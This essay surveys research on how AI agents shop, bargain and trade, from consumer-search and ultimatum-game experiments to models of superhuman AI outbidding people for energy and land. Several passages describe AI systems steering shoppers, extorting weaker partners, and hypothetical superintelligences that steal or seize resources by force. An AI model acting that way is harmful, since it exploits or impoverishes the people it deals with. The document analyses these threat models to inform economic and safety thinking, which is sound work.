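An AI that shops for a buyer can collect a hundred quotes for less than it costs her to collect two, which should defeat Diamond's argument. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) proves that in markets of similar firms, lower search costs never make buyers worse off as a group, even after sellers adjust their prices.

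*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated a car rental market with six AI sellers and gave half of the renters an assistant. Those renters saved $13.70 a day while the sellers' terms were fixed, and $8.70 after the sellers adapted by raising their daily rates and cutting their fees. About $3.70 of that came from renters who would otherwise have failed to book a car and paid for taxis. Renters without an assistant paid $0.40 more on average, too little to distinguish from zero. That is better than the model of hidden hotel fees would suggest, but the simulated renters read the terms on more than 80 percent of days, whereas hardly any real customers read them.

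Competition depends on buyers comparing offers, which current AI agents often fail to do. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which AI agents order meals from AI-run restaurants. Given the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result for customers. But every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it in 60 to 100 percent of cases. If an agent takes the first acceptable offer, the restaurant that answers fastest has little reason to charge less. Customers' total gain also fell when the search returned a hundred restaurants instead of three, by 4 percent with GPT-4o and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

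Bertrand competition also requires that a slightly lower price wins the sale. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues offered agents products that were identical except that one was cheaper. When the discount was 1 percent, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheapest product more than 63 percent of the time and GPT-4o about 25 percent. The newer GPT-4.1 still missed small discounts in about 9 percent of cases. These errors are becoming less common with each generation, and a few lines of ordinary code could remove them, so they are a poor guide to how future agents will shop.

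Steering by sellers may last longer, because sellers' systems improve too. Allouah and colleagues had an AI rewrite product descriptions to appeal to AI shoppers. One rewrite significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points. Sellers and platforms can steer agents without making false statements. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents on sites that change only the order, prominence and timing of true information, and finds that these changes make the agents' choices worse.

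An assistant that works for the shop can steer people too. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. A persuasive AI assistant got people to choose sponsored e-books much more often than a good position in search results did. But when participants could swap their book for a dollar, the researchers found no significant evidence that those who had been steered valued their books less.

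Even a loyal and competent agent can weaken competition by knowing its user too well. If six caterers serve the food a customer wants, but only one can also handle a guest's allergy on the right date, an agent that discovers this saves her from a bad choice but leaves her with one seller. If that seller realises it has no rival, it can charge her as much as she is willing to pay. Lucier and colleagues prove that more informative search can reduce buyers' surplus in this way.

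Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, find another way prices can rise when each seller has to charge everyone the same. An assistant that shows each buyer the two products that suit her best may compare a medium-quality product with a better one for some buyers and with a cheaper one for others. If 60 buyers in the first group would pay up to 80 dollars for the medium-quality product and 40 in the second would pay up to 45, its seller earns 4,800 dollars by charging 80 but only 4,500 by charging 45 and selling to all 100. The seller therefore keeps the higher price, which leaves the seller of the cheaper product under less pressure to cut its own. A seller that could set individual prices would charge the two groups differently.

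### One seller far ahead

Everything so far has assumed that rivals can supply something similar. Suppose an AI service is worth 1,000 dollars a month to a company and costs 50 to provide, so the surplus is 950. A rival with the same costs can go as low as 50. The most the leader can charge then depends on how good the rival's service is:

| Value of the rival's service | Highest price the leader can charge | Leader's largest surplus share |
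|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0% |
| 900 | 150 | 11% |
| 300 | 750 | 74% |
| No rival | 1,000 | 100% |

In the third row, the company would gain 250 by buying from the rival, so the leader has to leave the company at least that much. The company might still bargain the price well below 750. The final price, between 50 and 750, depends on patience, commitment and information, and a superhuman leader would have the advantage in most of these.

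Rivalry can limit what an AI takes even if it does not respect property. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models a superintelligence that could steal. It takes less if people can escape to a rival, because taking too much would drive away those who produce what it wants. If they have nowhere to go, a patient superintelligence still leaves them enough to keep producing, but they are worse off than if they could leave.

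For ordinary goods that many firms can supply, competition removes most of what an AI could gain by negotiating better, if buyers compare offers and sellers undercut each other. Competition limits an AI's gains much less when it invents drugs or designs that nobody else can match. The buyer's only protection then is the next best product, which may not be worth much.

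## Can refusing unfair offers protect the weaker party?

A buyer with no other seller can still refuse to buy. If the AI asks 98 dollars for the bicycle and she refuses, she loses a gain of 2 dollars and the AI loses a gain of 38. An AI that expected her to refuse would do better to ask 80. The protection depends on whether she would refuse, which economists have studied since 1982 with a simple game.

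In the ultimatum game, two strangers can share 10 dollars. One, the proposer, suggests a split, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses it. If she refuses, both get nothing and the game ends. If both care only about money, the responder should accept a single cent, because it is more than nothing, and the proposer should offer no more than that.

In ultimatum bargaining experiments, proposers usually offer much more than the minimum, and responders often refuse low offers. Werner Güth and two students, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze, ran the first experiment, using sums of 4 to 10 marks. According to Falk, in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the proposers offered 37 percent on average, and 7 of the 21 offered exactly half. A week later, offers averaged 32 percent, and responders refused 5 of the 21. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers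 and found an average offer of 40 percent, with 16 percent of offers refused. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, report that responders accept hardly any offers far below 20 percent.

### Large sums and computers

Most of these experiments used small sums. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in Indian villages with stakes ranging from 20 rupees to 20,000, or about 1,600 hours' pay. Proposers seldom make very low offers, so the researchers encouraged such offers by explaining the theory in the instructions. *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* (Karagözoğlu and Urhan, 2016) reports that the refusal rate in one version of the experiment fell from 46 percent at 20 rupees to 36 percent at 200, 20 percent at 2,000 and zero at 20,000.

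Refusing a fifth of the largest sum meant giving up 320 hours' pay, which few people would do to punish a stranger. People are therefore least likely to refuse where an uneven split costs them the most, as in the sale of a house. But it takes a very large sum to stop people refusing. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015) reports that, across the whole experiment, responders still refused more than a quarter of offers when the stake was about a month's income.

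People may also be more willing to accept a bad offer from a machine than from a person. In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, Sanfey and colleagues (2003) had 19 people respond to offers. They refused offers of 1 or 2 dollars out of 10 significantly more often when they thought the offer came from a person than when they thought it came from a computer. In *Money talks*, responders refused 34 percent of people's offers and 18 percent of computers' offers. Other experiments found almost no difference. In *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game*, responders accepted 52 percent of offers from people and 53 percent from a computer. In *There's Something about a Fair Split*, they refused 33.2 percent of unfair offers when a human proposer made the choice and 30.5 percent when a computer made it in the proposer's place.

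The results may differ because of who loses money when a responder refuses. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* finds that people refused 33.3 percent of unfair offers in the ordinary game, but only 6.5 percent when refusing did not hurt the proposer. Refusing a computer that has no use for money punishes nobody. An AI selling for a company is more like a computer choosing offers for a human proposer, so customers might refuse its offers nearly as often as a salesman's.

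The company could reduce this resistance by limiting the prices the AI can offer. In *There's Something about a Fair Split*, people refused an 8-to-2 split 47 percent of the time when the proposer could have offered an even one, but only 22 percent when no other offer was possible. An AI that truthfully says it has no authority to go below 98 dollars may therefore meet fewer refusals, unless customers blame the company for the restriction.

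### Yudkowsky's rule

A responder can also refuse on the basis of a rule rather than anger. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed accepting an unfair deal only if it leaves the other side worse off than a fair deal would. The rule does not define fairness, so the responder needs her own standard, such as an even split.

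In the ultimatum game, the responder can follow the rule by leaving her answer partly to chance. An offer of 3 out of 10 leaves the proposer 7. If she accepts it with a probability just under 5/7, the proposer gets slightly less than 5 on average, and so gains nothing by offering 3 instead of 5. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, suggests accepting an offer *q* below 5 with probability

(5 / (10 − *q*))^1.01

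The exponent is slightly above 1 so that the proposer's average payoff falls a little with every step away from 5. The table compares this formula with acceptance rates that Yudkowsky cites from an experiment with people.

| Offer | People accept | Proposer's average against people | Rule accepts | Proposer's average against the rule | Responder's average under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
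| 5 | 96% | 4.80 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 79% | 4.74 | 83% | 4.99 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 45% | 3.15 | 71% | 4.98 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 27% | 2.16 | 62% | 4.98 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 20% | 1.80 | 55% | 4.97 | 0.55 |

People punish very low offers much more harshly than the rule prescribes, but they barely punish an offer of 4. People who did well on a short test of careful reasoning were easier to exploit. They accepted 92 percent of offers of 4, so a proposer facing them would average 5.52 by offering 4 but only 4.95 by offering 5.

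Refusing every offer below 5 would also stop the seller from gaining by offering less, but it would lose many more deals. Suppose a seller sincerely believes that 4 is fair because it did more of the work. A responder who always refuses gets nothing from this seller, while one who follows the rule gets 3.33 on average.

Few customers would decide a purchase by rolling dice, but they can get the same effect by buying less. Suppose a service creates a surplus of 10 dollars a month, and the AI sets a price that leaves the customer 3. At an even split, the AI would gain 60 dollars a year. If she subscribes for only eight months, it gains 56. She gains 24, which is less than the 36 she would get from a full year but more than she would get by refusing entirely.

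### The rule against a superhuman seller

A responder can use the rule only if she knows how much an offer leaves the other side. If the surplus is 10 but she believes it is 6, an offer of 3 looks like an even split. She accepts it with certainty, and the AI keeps 7. The same happens with the bicycle if she believes the AI needs at least 76 dollars when it would accept 60. A price of 88 dollars then looks like the midpoint, and she gains 12 of the 40 dollars. The AI has not lied to her, because it never mentioned its minimum.

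Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe an experiment by Straub and Murnighan (1995) in which people were more willing to accept a tiny offer when they did not know how much money there was to share. Of 45 people, 29 said they would accept one cent without knowing the total, but only 11 said they would when they knew it was 10 dollars.

She also loses out if she guesses too high. If she thinks the surplus is 14, she considers 7 fair, and an offer of 5, which is an even split of the real surplus, seems to leave the AI 9. She accepts it with a probability just under 7/9, so she rejects an even split more than a fifth of the time. An AI that wanted to split evenly could prevent this by proving its costs. If it could easily prove them and won't, she has some reason to think they are low.

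She also has to go through with a refusal. Once the AI has offered 3, accepting pays her 3 and refusing pays nothing, so under standard decision theory she should accept, even if she had planned to refuse. Yudkowsky argues that she should instead choose the policy that brings her the best offers, given that the proposer may predict it, and stick to it. A superhuman AI might predict her very well. That is bad for a bluffer, but it helps someone who really would refuse, because the AI will offer her 5 without testing her.

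The AI might also commit to never offering more than 1. The rule doesn't depend on this commitment, so she still accepts 1 with a probability of 55 percent. The AI then averages 4.97, slightly less than it would have without the commitment.

Unlike a proposer in the ultimatum game, a patient AI can repeat its offer. If she accepts an offer of 3 with a probability of 5/7 each time, the AI's chance of a sale after two attempts is 92 percent, and its average gain rises to about 6.43. To protect herself, she has to keep the chance that she ever accepts below 5/7, and the simplest way is never to reconsider an offer she has refused. An AI agent acting for her could follow that rule more reliably than she could if she still wanted the bicycle a week later.

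Finally, refusing does not hurt an AI that can make the same deal with someone else. Yudkowsky warned in a 2013 post that punishing a bad price by trading less achieves nothing if the other side can get the same deal elsewhere. Suppose an AI employer has one job to fill and two suitable applicants, either of whom would create a surplus of 10. The first turns down an offer of 3, the second accepts it, and the AI still keeps 7. Güth and Kocher report that proposers keep considerably more than half when responders compete in this way. But an AI selling software can supply every customer at once, so a sale to one does not replace a lost sale to another.

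### Other people's habits

If the AI has to make everyone the same offer, a responder's protection also depends on how many others would accept a bad one. Yudkowsky calls such people doves. Suppose doves always accept 3 and everyone else follows the formula. Offering 3 then earns the AI more than offering 5 once about one responder in 120 is a dove. If the others accepted 3 only 45 percent of the time, as people did in the experiment, nearly half of all responders would have to be doves before offering 3 earned more. This may be why people refuse low offers more often than the formula prescribes.

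An AI that can tell people apart will offer the doves less and everyone else 5. That difference could teach the doves to refuse. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) simulates 100 human proposers and 100 human responders who tend to copy higher earners in their own role. Proposers offer either half or a tenth, and some responders refuse the tenth. Adding AI responders that always refuse low offers spread fairness much better than adding AI proposers that always offer half. One AI responder was enough when people copied success only loosely, but about 58 were needed when they copied it very closely.

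AI proposers did better still in most conditions when they offered half only to responders who would refuse anything less. Responders who accepted low offers earned less from these proposers, so they had a reason to copy those who refused. But people can act on that reason only if they notice that others got better terms, and those represented by the weaker agent in Anthropic's Project Deal did not seem to notice.

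### Extortion in repeated dealings

When two parties deal with each other for years, the stronger one can make its cooperation depend on the other's. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed how much it can take in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies can send each other customers every week, but no contract obliges them to. If both do, each earns 3. If neither does, each earns 1. If only one does, it earns 0 and the other earns 5. One company then decides whether to help as follows:

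- If both helped last week, it helps with a probability of 11/13.
- If only it helped, it helps with a probability of 1/2.
- If only the other company helped, it helps with a probability of 7/26.
- If neither helped, it does not help.

If the other company never helps, both companies earn an average of 1 a week in the long run. If it always helps, it earns 1.91 and the extortionate company earns 3.73. Whatever the other company does, the extortionate company's long-run gain above 1 is three times as large as the other's. The other company earns the most by helping every week, which gives it a quarter of the gain from cooperating. The extortionate company gets the other three quarters without lying or breaking a contract, using a strategy that consists of only four probabilities.

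The other company can resist by helping less often, which costs the extortionate company three dollars for every dollar the resisting company gives up. In 2014, Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski tested whether people would do this by having them play the repeated game against computer programs, some extortionate and some generous. The extortionate programs earned more than their human opponents, but they earned less than the generous programs because people refused to cooperate fully with the extortionate ones.

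A 2016 experiment by Zhijian Wang and colleagues is less encouraging. They used longer games and told people that their opponent was a computer, which is closer to dealing with a patient AI that everyone knows is an AI. People eventually cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, so the extortionate programs earned more.

### Refusing together

An employer that could easily replace any one worker may be unable to replace all of them at once. Yudkowsky mentions unions as a case where the ultimatum game describes bargaining well, since a union can shut a company down. Suppose an AI-run company needs 100 workers and offers each of them 3 out of the surplus of 10 that they create. The company can replace one worker who refuses, but if all 100 refuse and nobody else can do the work, it loses the 700 it would have kept. The union could instead follow Yudkowsky's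 rule by having its members work only 70 percent of their hours. The company would then gain 490, slightly less than the 500 it would get from an even split.

Each member has a reason to let the others refuse. The company could exploit this by offering 6 each to the ten most determined members and 3 to everyone else. If they all accept, it keeps 670. American labour law restricts such tactics. Once a majority of workers choose a union, the employer must bargain with it and generally may not make separate deals with individuals. Customers have no comparable institution. They can usually form a group to buy together, but if they merely agree on the most they will pay, competition law may treat them as a cartel.

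A rule that everyone must pay the same posted price would let customers who refuse high prices protect those who don't. Suppose every buyer values the bicycle at 100 dollars, but some refuse to pay more than 80. With individual prices, those buyers pay 80 and the rest pay 98. With a single price, the seller gains 20 on every buyer by charging 80, or 38 on each of the remaining buyers by charging 98. So the seller charges everyone 80 if more than about 47 percent of buyers refuse to pay more than that.

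A large buyer can also announce in advance the most it will pay. For about twenty years, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises England's health service, generally rejected new medicines that cost more than 20,000 to 30,000 pounds for each extra year of healthy life. Applying the same limit to every medicine makes refusal credible, but companies also learn how much they can charge. If the health service values a treatment at 30,000 pounds and announces that figure, a company whose costs are 10,000 can charge 30,000 and keep the whole surplus. To keep half the surplus, the health service would have to set the limit at 20,000. It would then have to reject another treatment that is also worth 30,000 but costs 25,000 to supply.

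## Can voluntary trade with AI leave people worse off than before?

The bicycle buyer can refuse any deal that leaves her worse off than her disagreement point, which is what she would get without a deal. But that point fell when the AI outbid the dealer across town for his shop. People could lose far more than a bargain on a bicycle if AI companies outbid them for land, energy or food.

### Outbid for electricity

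Suppose a technician earns 100 dollars a day and needs 10 units of electricity a day at 2 dollars each, which leaves her 80 dollars for everything else. AI companies then bid the price up to 12 dollars, so her electricity costs 120 dollars, more than she earns. One of the companies offers her a job at 130 dollars a day. Every other job still pays 100, so she accepts and has 10 dollars left over. She is 70 dollars a day worse off than before, even though nobody lied to her, forced her or broke a contract, and the job is better than her alternatives.

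She loses because she has to buy her electricity. Higher prices move money from people who buy a resource to people who own it. A neighbour on the old wage of 100 dollars, whose solar panels produce the 10 units he needs, loses nothing. If his panels produced 20 units, he could sell the other 10 for 120 dollars a day instead of 20 dollars.

The economics writer Noah Smith describes two historical parallels in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay reposted with clarifications in 2026. Agribusiness uses most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. In the late 1800s, farming for distant markets probably worsened a famine that killed millions in India. The second case is a poor example of free exchange because India was under colonial rule. But in both cases, richer buyers far away got resources that local people needed.

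### Mohseni's model

Mohseni asks when people as a whole can end up better off than before AI, if the AI cares nothing for them. The model has one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share *x* of it and the AI gets the rest. Four other quantities matter:

- κ is the AI's capability, or how much it achieves with each unit of resources.
- θ is its independence, the fraction of its output that it could still produce without human help. At 0 it depends on people completely, and at 1 it does not need them.
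- x̄ is the smallest share that keeps human workers and institutions going.
- *s* is how productive resources are in human hands, compared with before AI.

Before AI, people had all the resources (*s* = 1). If AI makes resources five times as productive, people need only a fifth of them, a share called *x*ₕ, to be as well off as before. The AI's baseline is κθ, what it could achieve with all the resources and no people.

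As long as people get at least x̄, the AI achieves κ(1 − *x*). It does better than its baseline if κ(1 − *x*) > κθ, or *x* < 1 − θ. People do better than theirs if *x* > *x*ₕ. Some share satisfies everyone if and only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, *x*ₕ)

Capability cancels out, because a more capable AI gains more from human help but also achieves more without it. If *x*ₕ is 0.2 and x̄ is no higher, an agreement that improves on both baselines exists only while the AI's independence is below 0.8:

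| AI's independence | Largest share the AI would accept | People's resources, allowing for productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 2.5 times as much as before AI |
| 0.7 | 30% | 1.5 times as much |
| 0.8 | 20% | The same |
| 0.9 | 10% | Half as much |
| 1 | 0% | Nothing |

These are the most people could get, and a strong bargainer would leave them less. Mohseni measures people's wellbeing as 1 − e^(−*sx*). Suppose the AI's independence is 0.5, people need a tenth of the resources to keep working, and they would lose half their former wellbeing if talks failed. With equal bargaining power, people get about 24 percent of the resources, which makes them slightly better off than before AI. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it gives them 10 percent, just enough to keep them working, and they have half their former wellbeing. The same would happen even if the AI depended on them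 completely, as long as it still had nearly all the bargaining power.

Competition between AIs for human partners can raise people's share to at most 1 − θ, because no AI will pay more for human help than it is worth to that AI. People can also undercut each other. Mohseni shows that if the AI can buy the same input from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal.

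### Which results require conflict?

The threshold of 0.8 depends on the strong assumption that the AI would have all the resources if it made no agreement. An AI that respects property could have them all only if it had already bought everything.

Suppose instead that people own a share *h* of the resources and the AI leaves it alone. Without a deal, the AI achieves κθ(1 − *h*), so it will accept any human share up to 1 − θ(1 − *h*). If people own 30 percent and the AI is fully independent, the most they can get is 30 percent instead of nothing, and they can get it by keeping what they own. If they also keep the technology that made resources five times as productive, they are one and a half times as well off as before, even though the AI doesn't need them.

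Mohseni accepts that people lose nothing if an independent AI can get what it wants without taking anything they have, but argues that an AI that outbids them for land, energy and materials can make them worse off without a war. That is true for the technician, who has to buy her electricity, but not for her neighbour, who has panels. An AI that follows the rules can impoverish people who do not own what they need to live. To impoverish people who do own these things, it would have to use force, break its contracts, or persuade them to sell for less than their property will later be worth to them.

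Averages can therefore be misleading. People together might own 30 percent of the resources, more than the 20 percent they need, while most individuals own almost none.

### Comparative advantage

The main argument for optimism is comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. In Smith's example, an hour of medical consultation is worth $1,000 if an AI provides it and $200 if a human doctor does. But the same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for medicine would give up $1,000, so the human doctor keeps her job.

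This works because computing power is scarce and the doctor does not use any. Smith acknowledges that people do use energy and land, and that AI owners might bid up the prices of both until others could not afford food. In the introduction to the 2026 repost, Smith favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much energy or land.

Yudkowsky objects that comparative advantage puts no floor under wages. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, gives an example with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

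| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours if Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 hot dogs | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is better at making both goods, yet each country saves time by trading. But the calculation assumes that the Sylvanians go on existing. If Freedonia could save 5 hours by using Sylvania's land itself, it would prefer the land to the trade, which saves it only 1 hour. Freedonia can outbid the Sylvanians for the land if they rent it, but if they own it, Freedonia has to offer a price they will accept or take it by force. In Yudkowsky's own examples, the weaker side had no property rights that the stronger side respected. People sent horses to glue factories once cars had replaced them, and Europeans took Native Americans' land.

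The same problem can arise with wages. Suppose a robot could do the technician's job each day with 2 units of electricity and some computing power that would otherwise earn the company 110 dollars. The most the company will pay her is 110 dollars plus the price of 2 units, while she needs enough to buy 10 units. At 12 dollars a unit, the company would pay up to 134 dollars and she needs 120. At 20 dollars a unit, it would pay up to 150 and she needs 200. She still has a comparative advantage, since the company would rather hire her for less than 150 dollars than use the robot, but she cannot live on that wage. *On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise warns that the market wage for much human work could fall below subsistence.

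The outcome would be very different if computing power were scarcer. If the robot's computing power could earn 1,000 dollars elsewhere, the company would pay the technician up to 1,040 dollars, even with electricity at 20 dollars. Scarce chips raise the maximum she can earn, while scarce energy mainly raises her cost of living. Smith argues that chips are likely to stay scarce because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, while energy prices have changed little.

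Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, reach the same condition using the example of an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it gains by paying people to maintain its servers, however intelligent it becomes. If it is short of energy, it would rather do the work itself than spend energy on keeping people alive. Salib and Goldstein add that an AI might buy people's resources, but this trade ends once it has bought the resources it values more than people do.

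A superintelligence could explain a deal to people, which weakens the argument some people make that it would no more trade with humans than humans trade with ants. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning pipes or driving pests off crops, for very little food, but nobody can explain the deal to them. A superintelligence would still have no reason to offer people a deal if a machine could do the work with fewer resources.

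### Rights for AI and the threat of theft

Salib and Goldstein propose legal rights for AIs mainly to prevent violence. In their model, a side that attacks while the other is peaceful gains 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each ordinary trade gives each side 3, so after 1,667 trades, each has gained more than it would have from a successful attack.

The argument leaves out discounting, on the grounds that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only if traders are extremely patient. If each trade is worth at least 0.06 percent less today than the one before it, even an endless series is worth no more than 5,000. The argument also compares trade with war, so it does not show that trade leaves people better off than they were before AI. People could prefer a poor wage to a fight and still be worse off than before.

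*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) also favours legal freedoms, which would let AIs pursue their goals openly and give them less reason to deceive people. According to Mohseni, Barnett also argues that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. This is plausible if the AI's goals have a limit, but an AI that can always use more energy will keep bidding for it, even if it has nothing against the people it outbids.

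Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that rights for AIs would make the economy grow faster, partly because AIs that could keep their earnings would work harder and innovate more. Even if AIs took half of everything, people would eventually have more than in an economy where companies owned all the AIs' work. This would take about 15 years if growth were 10 percent a year instead of 5. But both economies in that comparison have AI, so it doesn't show whether people would be better off than before, and it covers only total output. The supply of land does not double when output does, so a tenant might get cheaper medicine and software but be unable to afford a home. Windfall Trust proposes taxes and redistribution to address inequality, which would protect people who have nothing to sell.

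In Thompson's model, a superintelligence that can steal limits what it takes if it is patient enough. Suppose it can either take 40 from people every year, or take 100 this year and only 20 a year afterwards because people would then produce less. If δ is its discount factor, taking 40 every year is at least as good for it when δ × (100 − 20) ≥ 100 − 40, or δ ≥ 0.75.

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough to live on, so there is little to steal, and the AI has to pay them in advance if it wants more. Thompson calls this the bleakest situation, but by the model's ranking of payoffs, people do better in it than under the yearly theft. They may even get the full benefits of trade.

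An AI that follows the rules would not steal, so Thompson's results mostly concern what happens when the rules fail. Even then, each of these protections works only if the AI wants what people produce. An AI that can produce everything more cheaply itself loses nothing if people stop working.

### Human inputs and human property

These arguments differ partly over whether AI will keep needing people. Smith, like Salib and Goldstein, thinks it could for a long time, because more powerful AI would have more valuable uses for its limited chips. Mohseni assumes that AI's independence from people rises with its capability, but accepts that new tasks for humans might keep appearing. Yudkowsky's side seems stronger in the long run, because AI companies have good reason to relieve a shortage of chips, while people will always need some food, land and energy. But we can't tell from these models how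 soon human work would stop paying for these needs.

The other disagreement is about whether human property will keep its value. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Mohseni cites, argues that people could live on income from what they own if everyone accepted the same laws. Mohseni replies that once people have no leverage, the laws still need enforcement, either by another AI that cares about people or by a constraint inside the AI itself. A rule-abiding AI has that internal constraint by definition, so it will not seize anyone's house or savings.

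It can still change what those savings buy. A $100,000 pension fund buys 50,000 units of electricity at $2 each, but only 8,333 at $12. Most people's main asset is their ability to work, and AI would probably lower the value of skills, software and factories that it could replace, while raising the value of land and energy.

People could protect themselves by agreeing on terms while AI still needs them. Mohseni finds that both sides can lose if an AI that will later be stronger cannot promise to keep today's terms, because people may then halt its development even when continuing could benefit everyone. An AI that always keeps its contracts can make that promise. The technician, for example, could try to buy 30 years of electricity at 2 dollars a unit before the price rises. But an AI that foresaw the rise would refuse to sell at that price. A power company that did not foresee it might agree,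 but it could go bankrupt when it had to pay 12 dollars a unit for electricity it had promised to sell at 2, so she would be safer owning the panels.
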